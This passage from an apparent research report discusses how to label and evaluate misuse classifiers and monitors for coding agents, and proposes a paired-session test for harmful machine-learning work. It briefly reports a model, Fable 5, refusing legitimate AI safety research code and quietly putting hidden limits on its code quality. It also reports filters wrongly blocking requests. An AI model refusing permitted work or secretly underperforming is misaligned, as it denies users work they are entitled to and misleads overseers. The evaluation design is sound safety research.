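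One judge did not label 123 requests because its provider's content filter blocked them. These blocks were false positives too, since the researchers wanted the judge to classify the requests, not write the malware. People who build safety tests may need access arrangements like those for penetration testers.

The study can be misread because its labels don't distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones. Young and Moody assumed, based on the original collections, that the requests were harmful. They also didn't test how coding models respond to the requests, so the study gives no refusal rates.

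### What disagreement means for training a classifier

Judges would probably disagree more about whether a request is harmful than about whether it asks for code. The wording usually shows whether a request asks for code, but whether it is harmful may depend on who owns a server. Even the security experts who worked with Linder and colleagues disagreed about how much skill some requests required.

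A majority vote hides these disagreements. If five experts vote three to two that a request is harmful, it gets the same training label as one on which all five agree. The provider could instead train the classifier on the share of votes, *q*. A common training loss is

loss = −[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the classifier's prediction. The loss is lowest when *p* = *q*, so the classifier learns to predict 0.6 for the disputed request and 1 for the clear one. A score of 0.6 would then mean that about 60% of experts would call the request harmful. It would not mean that 60% of the people who send it are attackers, which is the probability a provider needs when it sets a blocking threshold.

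Removing disputed requests from the data would make the classifier look more accurate, but the classifier would learn little about the cases where honest users most often get blocked. It would be better to keep these requests and report the results for them separately.

High agreement can also hide a serious problem when one label is very rare. In four of the eight collections, more than 99% of the requests asked for code. The judges agreed on 85 to 99% of the labels in those four, yet kappa was close to zero or slightly negative, because judges who almost always say "code" will nearly always agree by chance. Real traffic is just as lopsided, except that almost all of it is harmless. Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of 10,000 sessions as harmful, and only two of their flags match. They agree on 99.84% of the sessions, but kappa is only about 0.2, and they disagree about 16 of the 18 sessions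 that either flagged.

Wrong labels also limit how well anyone can measure a good classifier. If 1% of the sessions labelled harmless are really harmful, a perfect classifier will flag them and appear to have a false positive rate of 1%. Nobody could use those labels to confirm a rate of 0.1%.

The collections in *Code as a Weapon* would be risky training data for another reason. About a fifth of the 6,675 requests are the ordinary-looking developer requests mentioned earlier, which can lead a model to put links to scam websites in its code. The danger is in the model's answer, and an honest developer could easily send the same request. A classifier trained to treat every request in the collections as a sign of a malicious user would learn to flag honest developers too.

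### A paired test for machine learning code

None of these tests covers harmful machine learning work. The requests used by Anthropic and by Xu and colleagues concern cybersecurity, and *Code as a Weapon* covers malicious software and security knowledge. The closest measurement is Anthropic's count of how often Fable 5 refused to help with code for AI safety research, but that count includes only legitimate requests.

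A better test would use pairs of sessions with the same code and almost the same wording. One fact would differ, and the agent would be able to find it in the project. The examples discussed so far suggest four kinds of pair:

| What differs | Session to help with | Session to stop | Where the agent can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Fine-tuning an image model on a mug | Fine-tuning it on a named woman, with sexual captions and no consent | Caption file |
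| Scale | Training a model with 1 billion parameters for a course | Training one with 1 trillion parameters to compete with the best models | Settings and project notes |
| Permission | Collecting answers from a model whose owner allows it | Collecting them through 300 accounts with false names | Account list |
| Deployment | Recognising employees at an office door | Recording who attends a union meeting | Camera settings |

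Each pair would also need a third version without the decisive fact. A monitor can't know which kind of user it is dealing with there, so the test would measure its default response. The researchers could build and run the test in four steps:

1. Write several hundred pairs, using fictional people and synthetic pictures. Include difficult legitimate cases, such as a library maintainer who needs trillion-parameter settings to test the software.
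2. Have at least five experts label the sessions independently as "help", "ask first" or "stop". The group should include machine learning engineers, privacy specialists and people who investigate misuse. No expert should see both versions of a pair, because the difference would reveal the expected answer.
3. Keep every vote. If most experts give both versions the same label, move the pair to a separate set of disputed cases.
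4. Run each session with the model alone, with the classifier alone on a recorded session, and with the whole system, and note which model answered.

For the scale pairs, the experts would need a written policy on which training runs the provider wants to stop. Without one, they would be judging whether frontier development should be restricted at all, and we would learn little about the monitor from their disagreement.

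A monitor should get credit for a pair only if it helps with the legitimate session and stops the harmful one. A monitor that looked only at the training code would treat both versions alike, so it would get no pairs right, although it would judge half of the individual sessions correctly. One that guessed at random would get at most 25% of the pairs right. With 400 pairs, the margin of error would be at most about 5 percentage points, compared with about 13 for 61 pairs.

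The researchers should also run the agent's code and compare its quality between the two versions, since a count of refusals would miss hidden limits like Fable 5's. To estimate false positives in daily use, they would need a separate set of several thousand ordinary machine learning sessions, because every pair is deliberately close to the boundary.

Even a perfect score would apply only to sessions where the monitor can see the decisive fact. If a user runs the fine-tuning script elsewhere, for example, the monitor sees only the third version. Developers could train on the pairs if all of them were published, so the researchers should keep some private and replace them regularly.
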